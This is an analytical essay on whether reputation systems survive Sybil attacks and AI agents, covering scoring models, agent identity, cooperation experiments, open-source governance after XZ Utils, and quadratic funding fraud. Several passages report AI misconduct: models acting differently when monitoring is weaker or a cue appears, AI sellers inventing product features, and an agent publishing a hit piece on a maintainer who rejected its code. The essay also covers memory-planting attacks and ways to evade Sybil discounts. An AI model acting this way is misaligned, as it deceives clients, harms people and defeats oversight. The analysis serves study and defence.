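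Prost proves a limit on cheating in a simplified model where each trick has a constant effect. If some combination of tricks raises every score by more than it costs, the attacker can keep gaining. Otherwise, the gain can't exceed the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest honest scores. For example, someone with honest scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 could gain at most 0.3. Prost doesn't claim to have shown that MagMell always meets the condition for this limit.

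In simulations, 400 citations from fake identities raised a newcomer with one strong paper by 42 percentage points in the rankings when MagMell's scores were averaged. When the minimum score was used instead, the newcomer fell by 62 points. Cheating on a small scale could still help, since adding five AI-generated papers raised the newcomer by about 3 points. A coalition of 5% of authors also evaded checks that flagged only the most unusual 2%, because it was large enough to change what counted as usual. A fixed limit on how many citations authors could return prevented this in the simulation.

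The added security disadvantages honest authors. The correlation between rank and true quality was 0.51 under the minimum, compared with 0.62 under the average. About 5% of honest authors lost at least ten points in the rankings because of a check and would have to wait for a person to review their case. Among honest authors with unusual habits, 9.5% did.

These results come from invented data, and nobody has built MagMell. Some checks may be weaker against agents than they look. One treats a review as suspicious if it arrives sooner than a normal reading speed would allow, such as five minutes for a 7,000-word paper, but an agent could wait half an hour before posting. Prost notes that limits of this kind work only if extra identities are costly.

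### A traitor with a good record

A Sybil-proof rule ensures that nobody gains by creating extra identities. It doesn't protect against a single account that does honest work for years, earning its score the same way everybody else does, and then betrays the people who trust it, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.

Anduin's proof no longer applies once honest buyers have paid the attacker's service. Their payments raise its score and earn the attacker a profit. *AgentValve* limits losses to the trust that others have extended to an agent, but honest work increases that trust. An agent that completes a hundred $100 jobs can build up $10,000 of trust and, if each job costs $95 to do, earn $500. It could then accept $10,000 of new orders and disappear.

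*AgentValve* also limits only the amount at risk at one time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the complaint deadline, the system treats the payment as neutral and restores the capacity, so the attacker can cheat again. Subtle sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in software, could easily go unnoticed that long.

MagMell compares an author's recent record with their long-term one, which can reveal a change only after it has begun. In the simulation, it also left 98% of honest criticisms unresolved, mainly because too few independent readers had looked at the criticised papers. Those papers averaged 1.4 such readers, compared with 79 for papers that reviewers had endorsed.

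One partial remedy is to score each topic separately, so that trust earned in one kind of work doesn't count in another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* and have tested it in simulations. They describe attackers who behave well on one topic and use the resulting reputation to cheat on another. With separate scores, an agent couldn't use a record of good translations to get control of a payroll, but it could still build a record in payroll work and then steal from its payroll clients.

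Other designs accept that some betrayals will succeed and try to limit the losses. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol in which each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of dealings per user, however many users there are, so losses become a smaller share of activity as people deal with one another more. This is useful when there are many small dealings, but it helps little if one bad software update can compromise every computer that installs it.

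### What newcomers pay

If new accounts started with any useful amount of trust, an attacker could open thousands and collect it. Stokkink therefore treats starting with no trust as a basic requirement for reputation systems without a central authority. But he finds that real systems have to relax the strict rules somewhere, for example by giving well-known identities some initial credit. Honest newcomers without that credit have to earn trust, much like newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

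In Anduin, a new provider has no score until another customer of the buyer's known providers tries it. The test was stricter, excluding providers with fewer than two customers. A new buyer gets no recommendations because it has no past payments to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting new buyers with a list of approved providers, which brings back the central gatekeeper that open markets try to avoid.

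*AgentValve* sells new providers their first trust. A provider pays a non-refundable fee, and a trusted account extends it the same amount of capacity, so being able to accept a $50 order costs $50. An attacker can't profit from this initial trust alone, because it could steal at most what it had paid. An honest provider pays the same fee, and if it makes a 5% profit on its work, it has to complete $1,000 of orders to recover a $50 fee.

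MagMell places a new author at about the 27th percentile. In the simulation, excellent newcomers reached the middle of the rankings in 14 weeks, or in 10 if readers spent a tenth of their reading on little-read papers. Good researchers whose work the field was slow to recognise took about 70 weeks. Starting everyone in the middle would remove most of this wait, but about half of honest authors could then improve their rank by rejoining under a new name. Even with a start at the 27th percentile, 23% could do this. Prost therefore relies on entry checks, such as proof of personhood or a member who vouches for the newcomer, to make a second name hard to get.

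## Can a reputation attach to an AI agent at all?

A reputation score is useful only if the account it describes keeps behaving roughly as it did before. That is usually a fair assumption about a person. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this assumption does not hold for agents built on language models, and that institutions should stop trying to govern such agents through reputation.

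### Eight preconditions

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. People observe how a party behaves, reward or punish it, and add the result to a record, which affects who deals with that party next. Drawing on biology, game theory and economics, they list eight conditions for this loop. The party must keep one identity over time (persistent identity), and its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour (behavioural continuity). It must deal with others repeatedly (iteration), and both sides must remember what happened (memory). Third parties must be able to see its conduct or get reliable reports of it (observability). A bad reputation must hurt it (sanction sensitivity), a new identity must be hard to get (costly identity), and others must learn from seeing it punished (social learning).

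People meet these conditions, on this account, largely because each of us has one body, which lasts, feels pain and is hard to copy. Agents fail them for four reasons:

- **Their parts can be swapped.** An agent combines a model, standing instructions, tools, a memory store and the code that connects them. An operator can replace any of these and keep the agent's name. One name can even hide several agents running on different models.
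- **Their personas change.** The character that a model presents depends on its training and instructions, and it can drift during a long conversation.
- **Their memory is detachable.** Using a model does not change its weights, the numbers fixed in training. A lesson therefore lasts only as long as it stays in the text that the model receives. An agent told that it has been to jail may sound contrite until somebody clears that text. Attackers can also plant false memories, and Hu and colleagues cite one method that succeeded 98.2% of the time.
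- **They are easy to copy.** An operator can replace a banned agent with an identical one in seconds.

Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled whether to hold the whole person responsible for what one state did. Hu and colleagues argue that agents are a harder case because agents lack even a shared body. They also think ratings do harm, because clients trust highly rated agents with too much and operators who could be regulated hide behind a score for which nobody is responsible.

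### How far the argument reaches

One objection is that companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation works through people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who face prosecution. But an agent's reputation could work through its operator in the same way, and they accept that this is possible for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They expect this link to weaken as agents hire other agents, because the person at the top will be blamed for conduct they barely understood or controlled. They also expect that some agents will eventually pay for their own computing and have no operator. That may happen, but institutions can still refuse to deal with agents that nobody answers for.

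They also don't expect better models to solve the problem. Even if a model had a more stable character, its operator could still replace it with another. A model that kept learning after its release could remember a punishment, but its behaviour would keep changing, so its older record would become less informative.

Product reviews are a harder case for Hu and colleagues, because reviews help people choose kettles even though a bad review can't punish a kettle. They answer that products are physically stable and that manufacturers are liable for defects. Both points are true, but they concern different functions of a reputation. Reviews help buyers screen kettles because each new kettle resembles the last, while liability deters the manufacturer from making defective ones. Screening mainly needs a persistent identity, continuity and observability, while sanction sensitivity matters for deterrence.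 An agent that feels nothing can therefore have an informative record if it keeps behaving the same way, so the claim that reputation needs all eight conditions is too strong.

Hu and colleagues also go too far in saying that no Sybil-proof score can exist for agents. The theorem they rely on, by Cheng and Friedman, covers only rules that treat all accounts alike.

### An update after 500 good jobs

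Suppose an agent has paid 500 invoices for clients without a mistake. If the jobs were similar and independent, a client can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 0.6% of the time. That estimate may no longer hold after the operator updates the model.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how changing the underlying model affects an agent's behavior. They gave three models the same persona and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then asked each model to make decisions from 12 regulated fields and challenged its first answers. Gemma 4's final answers followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash's 93.8%. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%, while keeping the agent's name. Switching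 between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference.

These gaps are small and come from one set of multiple-choice problems, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely significant. Still, a client could not have discovered them by asking, because in every run the model had promised beforehand to put the rules first.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view from Hu and colleagues about what an agent is. It defines a persistent agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as replaceable if someone with authority approves the change. This definition could settle which agent inherits the 500 jobs and any debts. A client still wouldn't know how the agent will behave after the change, which the paper treats as a separate question.

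A marketplace could attach the record to the operator instead. The record would then survive the update, and any penalty would fall on someone who can care about it. But the client needs to know how well this operator handles updates, and the 500 jobs are little evidence of that. If this is the first update, the client has no past updates to judge by. Even after ten updates without trouble, a client could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the operator's updates go wrong.

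Another option is to attach the record to one verified version of the agent. The 500 jobs then stay with the old version, and the new one starts from zero. The new version would need to complete 59 jobs without a failure before a client could be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. This reflects what the client knows more accurately, but it gives operators a reason to put off updates, including ones that fix security flaws.

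Defining a version of an agent is also hard. Hu and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change resets its reputation. They admit that nobody has settled how fine-grained this should be. An agent that remembers its clients changes its memory with every job, so a strict rule would reset its record after each one. Leaving memory out would avoid this, but the agent would then keep its record even after an attack that planted false memories.

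A bond could protect clients while the new version builds a record. If a bad payment could cost a client $300, a $300 bond covers the loss whichever model made the mistake. But the bond doesn't make the mistake less likely if the operator failed to foresee it. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomic, but they class this as economic regulation, not reputation. That distinction probably matters little to a client who gets the money back. Gatta and colleagues show that the cost of a bond can also change how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

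The three remedies meet different preconditions:

| Precondition | Attach the record to the operator | Attach it to a verified version | Require a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Yes, if the operator can't change names | Until the next update | No |
| Behavioural continuity | Weakly | Mostly, in familiar conditions | No |
| Iteration | Yes | While the version is in use | No, but it matters less |
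| Memory | Yes | No | No |
| Observability | No | Partly, by showing which software acted | No |
| Sanction sensitivity | Yes, if the operator loses income | No | Yes, up to the amount of the bond |
| Costly identity | Yes, with identity checks | No | Yes |
| Social learning | Yes, among operators | No | Yes, if others see the penalty |

A marketplace can combine them, for example by showing the operator's whole history alongside the current version's and requiring a bond until the current version's history is long enough. No combination makes an agent's errors observable, so somebody still has to notice that an invoice went to the wrong account and trace the error to the agent.

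### Do agents themselves respond to reputation?

In that scheme, the operator is the party sensitive to sanctions. If agents also protected their own reputations, clients would have a second safeguard. Researchers have looked for this behavior in games.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a donor can give up *c* points to give a stranger a larger benefit of *b* points. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If everyone refuses to help a known refuser, refusing saves the donor *c* points now but loses *b* points in the next round. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *γb* is at least *c*, where *γ* is the weight an agent gives to the next round's points relative to this round's.

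In the open-ended version of the game, four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) never donated when nobody else could learn what they had done. When recipients could gossip by posting public comments about donors, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode donated every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, Kimi-K2 73%, and Qwen3-235B 69%. In games with a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as theory predicts. Some chat models donated even when it did not benefit them, including GPT-4o mini, which donated 36% of the time without gossip.

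The reasoning models therefore seem to have calculated that a good reputation was worth having. The instructions helped by explaining how to find the best strategy in such games. Without that explanation, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Kimi-K2 cooperated less.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) also reports large effects, from a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with selfish personalities and some with public-spirited ones, assessed themselves and one another in writing. They could also gossip and cut off partners they disliked. Cooperation reached 93% in a prisoner's dilemma (9% without RepuNet), 85% in a voluntary energy-saving scheme (19% without) and 98% in an investment game (17% without).

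Gossip contributed little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive and so gave few warnings. Without it, cooperation was still 90%, 81% and 96%. When agents could gossip but kept no assessments, cooperation fell to 46%, 29% and 26%. Fear of a bad reputation may not explain this effect, because the assessments also helped agents avoid bad partners, and having to assess its own conduct after each encounter may have led an agent to behave better. Hu and colleagues note that RepuNet's agents kept stable identities and configurations and faced no attackers, and they doubt that these conditions will hold in open markets.

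Reputation did much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with other ways of encouraging cooperation. *CoopEval* collected more than 50,000 decisions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. In the repetition and reputation conditions, agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

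| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Reputation: the partner's own recent history | 0.32 |
| Reputation: also the histories of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. The margins of error for the two kinds of reputation overlap, so it is unclear whether the longer histories made things worse. More worryingly, agents in the reputation games cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so an agent in such a population gains little from a good reputation.

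The explanation may be that these agents saw raw histories and had no shared view of good conduct. Tewolde raises this possibility in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* and cautions that the test compared particular designs, so other reputation systems might do better. The gossip study supports this explanation. Its agents gave their judgements in words, and most models cooperated far less when Zhu and colleagues replaced the words with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning. Contracts need less interpretation because they change the payoffs directly. A payment that an agent owes if it defects is close to a bond.

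### Ratings and honesty in simulated markets

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers wrote competing product listings in a simulated market. Sellers who invented product features drew complaints, which lowered their ratings and then their sales, but this penalty alone barely changed how much they invented.

The sellers became more honest when the software added a short note after each fall in rating, telling them to reconsider what might have hurt their reputation and sales but not mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. Without lasting memory, sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

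Two other simulations also found that ratings alone had weak effects. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to play experts who diagnose a problem and sell the repair, as a garage does. Letting customers recognise experts who had treated them badly had small and inconsistent effects on fraud over 16 rounds. Instructing the experts to care about fairness or total welfare almost eliminated dishonesty in one-off dealings and kept it rare in repeated ones. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o sellers exploited a market that relied on ratings. They deceived buyers less when they could stake money on a claim about quality, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged it.

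### Why a game is a poor test of deterrence

In all these experiments, researchers gave the agent a goal and told it how the game or market worked. The agent could not leave, take a new name or hand over to another model. Good behaviour under those conditions is evidence that an agent can work out when cheating is a bad idea. Outside the game, a rating will deter an agent only if the agent also knows that its conduct affects the rating, and the rating matters for its current goal.

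If an agent's only instruction is to win a particular contract by Friday, a terrible review the following Monday would harm the operator but have no bearing on the agent's task. The agent is playing a game with a known last round, and in such a game Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate. The operator can change this by telling the agent to protect the account's reputation, much as the added note did for Yang and colleagues' sellers. An operator who plans to abandon the account after one large fraud would leave that instruction out. Deterrence therefore depends on the operator's incentives, even when the agent responds perfectly to its own.

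### When the stakes rise

If the 500 invoices were all for $20, they are not direct evidence of how the agent would handle a $50,000 payment, just as a seller's small sales are not direct evidence of how the seller would handle a large one. Another 5,000 small payments would not change that, and an agent can complete them in a few hours.

A dishonest operator may be waiting for a larger payment before cheating, as a human fraudster might. An agent's conduct can also change without anyone planning it. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models behaved well under evaluation but differently when a particular cue appeared or when monitoring was weaker. Even an accurate record of small or closely watched jobs could therefore miss the conduct that matters most.

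Copying makes this worse, because a hundred agents running on one model might all misbehave if they meet the same cue, whereas a firm's hundred employees are unlikely to all give in to the same temptation on the same day. Hu and colleagues cite an index of AI agents in which most products rely on three families of models. A client who splits a large order among ten agents with separate spotless records may therefore not be reducing the risk, since all ten could fail together.

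Clients can get better evidence by occasionally placing a large order they could afford to lose and that looks like any other. They can also raise an agent's limit in steps. Doubling the limit after each successful stage raises it from $20 to more than $50,000 in 12 steps, and each stage tests the agent at half the next limit. Neither method catches an agent that misbehaves only in circumstances the client hasn't thought to create.

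Hu and colleagues would rather limit what agents can do in the first place. The basic reason, given in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Besides binding identity to configuration, Hu and colleagues propose checking agents' actions against a declared specification as they happen, and automatically restricting or stopping any agent that departs from it. For example, a payment system could suspend an agent whose spending suddenly accelerates, or require a person to approve any payment above $1,000, however good the agent's record is.

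Such controls work whether or not the agent cares about its reputation, so they suit large and irreversible actions better than ratings do. They are weaker where bad work looks like good work, since a spending limit won't reveal a hidden flaw in software or a misleading paragraph in a report. Hu and colleagues also expect an arms race between monitors and agents that learn to look normal. They play down the loss of privacy because they think agents have no relevant privacy interests of their own, but the clients whose invoices and messages pass through an agent do have such interests. Somebody also has to write the specification and run the monitor. A client who can't inspect that work has to decide whether to trust whoever did it, and will probably start by looking at their track record.

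## Does governance by contribution survive?

Online communities use track records to decide who gets power, much as clients use them to decide whom to hire. In an open-source project, contributors whose changes are consistently good may get commit rights, which let them change the code directly. On English Wikipedia, editors can change certain protected articles once they have made 500 edits and had an account for 30 days. Some blockchain organisations give members extra votes for recorded work, and some pay grants to projects that have already proved useful.

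Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that open-source contribution produces maintainers as well as software. Newcomers learn how the project works, and maintainers find out whether the newcomers are competent and committed. Both depend on the newcomers having done the work themselves.

### When effort was a filter

Before AI, a plausible code change took time and some knowledge of the project. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a separate study of project policies, says maintainers could infer from that effort that the change was probably worth reviewing. They could also infer that a newcomer who had worked that hard might become a long-term contributor, even if the change itself was poor. The team behind the programming language Zig treats the first review as a way to develop a future colleague, and it bans AI-written contributions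 because reviewing them doesn't serve that purpose.

The effort once needed to contribute also kept good people out. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that this effort excluded people and that many projects worked hard to reduce it. AI reduces it further, but reviewing a change still takes a person about as long as before. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month.

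Paying for contributions makes the problem worse. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

### XZ Utils

The XZ Utils attack shows that someone could gain dangerous power through useful contributions even before AI agents could make them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor called Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and many useful ones afterwards. Lasse Collin, the project's founder, maintained it as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it, partly because of long-term mental health problems. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about the slow progress and urged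 him to hand over control. They were probably Sybils, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a release the following March. In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. That month's release also contained an extra script, missing from the public source code, that built the backdoor into the software. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands remotely without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it about a month later, after it had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora.

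The early patches still look fine, so reviewing them more carefully would not have exposed the plan. The danger came with Jia Tan's promotion, because a co-maintainer could add code that nobody else had approved (The Intercept, 2024). A personhood check might have forced the attacker to recruit real people to play Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who may have been one real person with one account.

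One attacker could use agents to write both the patches and the complaints, and try this on a hundred projects at once. But agents also help maintainers. Collin needed a co-maintainer because he was short of time, and a maintainer with a good coding agent has less reason to give a stranger control.

### Who may submit work

Few projects with a policy on AI have banned it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but …*, examined 281 policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code, while 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and understanding the code. However, only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy.

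Some maintainers now check the contributor before looking at the code. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that blocks code from anyone a trusted member hasn't approved. Each project decides whom to approve and why, as Hashimoto explains in a statement quoted in Willison's *Vouch*.

According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with write access to a project can vouch, and the newcomers they approve cannot vouch for others. This avoids the chain of vouching Sybils that Douceur described. Approved newcomers can submit code, but maintainers still decide whether to accept it. Maintainers can also block someone by "denouncing" them.

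In Hashimoto's own projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves and say how they would like to help. An agent can easily write this introduction, and Jia Tan would have passed. Vouch is useful against people who send careless changes to every project they find, because they have to make contact first.

Projects can also accept one another's lists, which saves newcomers from repeating the process but gives each approval more weight than it deserves. rosslazer's *Show HN* describes an index that turns public Vouch lists into a score for each contributor. Approval from a project with many stars counts for more, and the developer planned to let projects use the scores to admit people automatically. Someone approved by one project for a polite greeting could then be admitted to another without review. People can also buy stars, which could make a project's approvals count for more.

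It is unclear how many projects use Vouch. Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars for Vouch 11 days after its release, but stars measure interest at best. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 39% said they were likely to adopt identity checks or endorsements, compared with 73% for stricter automated tests.

GitHub has given maintainers simpler controls. Since February 2026, they have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, GitHub (2026) added an optional cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a project. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub then let projects restrict who can open issues (bug reports and requests), according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). By August, an organisation could set one cap for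 all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

A cap makes contributors choose which work to submit, and an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit. But if the cap is three, someone with ten accounts can still have 30 pull requests open. The cap also applies to each project separately, so it would barely have affected Kai Gritun, who rarely sent a project more than one change. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is looking at controls that work across projects. It also plans to let maintainers exempt accounts automatically, based on signals such as account age or a previously accepted change. An attacker could qualify by buying an old account or having an agent fix one small bug.

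### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a speed improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for people. About half an hour later, according to DeepakNess, the agent posted a link to an article accusing him of gatekeeping and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had supervised it very little, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

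The agent's rule makes sense if a project only wants faster code. But the task was labeled "Good first issue", as Willison notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Projects use that label for easy tasks that help newcomers learn, so an agent that completes one takes away somebody's practice. The maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, bar AI from such tasks for this reason. Matplotlib also required a person who could show that they understood the change, according to Shambaugh's account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

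Incidents like this can make it harder for volunteers to say no. Collin faced pressure from a few probable Sybils, who had to write each complaint. An agent can publish a personal attack after every rejection, while its anonymous operator risks little.

### What honest newcomers lose

GitHub admits that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. The best available data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Afroz and colleagues compared pull requests to 294 popular projects in 2025 with the trend from the previous two years. The acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the trend, which implies a fall from about half to about two-fifths. The rate for repeat contributors was only 3% below.

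Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI. One-time contributors may have submitted worse work, or maintainers may have become quicker to reject strangers. Only the second would mean that honest newcomers were less likely to have work of the same quality accepted. Hora and colleagues consider it an open question whether bans and limits discourage legitimate contributors.

Most newcomers write little code. Pinto and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turned them all away would lose very little code at first, but it would also lose anyone among them who might have become a maintainer.

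In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 people with experience of code review, respondents put more weight on how a newcomer took part in the current review than on the reputation shown on their profile. A newcomer without a history can therefore earn attention by explaining a change and responding well to criticism. But agents can write those replies too, and doing so convincingly may soon take as little effort as producing a convincing patch.

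### Funding votes

Fake contributors can do more direct damage when each one adds to a payout. Quadratic funding, set out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, is a way to divide a subsidy among projects according to how many people support them. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

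If one donor gives $100, the project receives (√100)², or $100, so there is no subsidy. If 100 donors give $1 each, it receives (100 × √1)², or $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Projects with broad support receive more because each donor has little reason to pay for benefits to others, so projects that benefit many people would otherwise be underfunded.

An operator can split $100 of its own money among 100 accounts and give it all to its own project. It gets the $100 back along with the $9,900 subsidy. If each account needs a verified identity costing $30, the operator still makes $6,900. In practice, the subsidy comes from a limited fund. If the fund can pay only a tenth of the amount the formula gives, the subsidy falls to $990 and the operator loses $2,010 on the same attack.

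Real people can also exploit the formula by trading support. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two project owners who would each have put the same amount into their own project. If each has $100 and instead splits it evenly between the two projects, both projects receive (√50 + √50)², or $200. Personhood checks can't prevent this, because both donors are real. One owner could keep the other's $50 and give nothing back, but in larger groups the trade can stay profitable even if some members cheat.

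Quadratic voting has a similar weakness. If an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, 100 tokens give 10 votes in one account but 100 votes across 100 accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates what it would cost to match honest voters' power in five blockchain organisations. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker who could split tokens freely would need about $75,000. One vote per token removes the advantage of splitting and raises the cost to about $300 million, but it gives the rich the most say. An organisation that wants to limit the influence of both wealth and fake accounts has to know how many people are voting.

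Optimism, a blockchain project that pays retroactive grants, used a fixed group of voters who could not divide their votes among new accounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under quadratic voting, two such voters with different favourite projects could still collude and each gain about 41% more voting power.

### Gitcoin's fake donors

Gitcoin has run quadratic funding rounds for open-source and other projects, and its records show how common fake donors can be. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) reports that Gitcoin flagged 27.9% of users, who had made 21.7% of the donations. *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that in round 14, in 2022, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors (36%), who had made 27% of the donations. Gitcoin estimated that excluding them kept $879,000 from going to the wrong projects.

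The 36% figure is probably too high, because the process flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as human reviewers would have. Adjusting for this gives about 22%. Many of the fake donors wanted airdrops from the projects they supported, not the subsidy, but their donations still distorted the results because donations determined where the subsidy went.

Mistakes can also harm the projects that receive fake donations. *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* describes how a reviewer shut out a project that had a working product and would normally have qualified. The reviewer was suspicious partly because Sybils had repeatedly donated to it. Earlier reviewers had cleared the project, since Sybils hoping for free tokens may donate without its encouragement. If such donations count against the recipient, a rival could use Sybils to get a project excluded.

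These figures show that people already found it worthwhile to create thousands of fake donors in 2021 and 2022, before agents could run accounts well.

### Discounts for donors who behave alike

One defence is to reduce the subsidy when the same accounts keep supporting the same projects. The quadratic formula makes this easy because it adds a bonus of 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) for every pair of donors. A hundred donors who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, which makes up the $9,900 subsidy. If a funding round cuts the bonus by 90% for pairs of donors who behave alike, the subsidy for 100 identical Sybils falls to $990.

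Gitcoin's listed defences include "pairwise bounding", which limits the bonus for each pair of donors. *New Online Communities* (2023) describes two related methods. "Offset match", which the paper calls somewhat crude, pools donors and discounts their contributions according to how closely they correlate. "Eigen match" adds information about each donor's behaviour by finding the main patterns in the network of donations.

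Agents can defeat such discounts by giving each account different interests. Suppose each of the 100 Sybils also gives $4 to a different mix of genuine projects. If that is enough to remove the discount, the operator has spent $400 to recover $8,910. The extra donations might also earn free tokens. Human operators may already have done something similar. The brief on round 14 suggests that a group of Sybils might donate to its own project while also trying to collect free tokens, partly to hide the pattern.

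None of this evidence tests the discounts against AI agents, but attackers probably have the advantage. *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* anticipated an arms race, since attackers can study an open system's detection rules and adapt. A discount still forces attackers to give money to other people's projects. To make that expensive, the organisers would have to require more varied giving, which many honest donors couldn't afford.

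Discounts also penalise honest communities. The residents of a small town may all support the same school, library and clinic because they live near them. People who let the same AI assistant choose their donations may also look like Sybils, because their donations alone don't distinguish them from accounts run by one operator.

### Contributing without deciding

Communities could welcome useful work from anyone, including agents, without automatically giving contributors power. The maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, already accept many agent-written changes. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the maintainer Nicholas Tindle compares this to having somebody else pay for the computing. Contributors have to follow a template, pass automated tests and sign a legal agreement in a browser, and the signing step usually involves a person. AutoGPT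 now receives few changes that don't work, but some don't fit its plans.

Judging work on its merits is easiest when checking it takes little effort. DuckDB, a database project, distinguishes bug fixes, which reviewers can verify, from new features, which require judgement about design. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, permits AI-written code if contributors disclose it but prohibits AI-written bug reports. Tests can catch faulty code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks genuine until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it.

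Even a thousand good patches don't show how many people are behind an account, so a community where each person should have one vote needs a membership list or a personhood check.

A project needs evidence of someone's good intentions before giving them unreviewed access, and 28 months of useful work didn't provide it at XZ Utils. Projects can reduce the need for that evidence by requiring a second maintainer to approve every change and release, including maintainers' own. They can also build releases automatically from the public code, which would have left out Jia Tan's extra script. Personhood credentials could help ensure that the two maintainers aren't one person with two accounts, but an attacker could still pay somebody to be the second.

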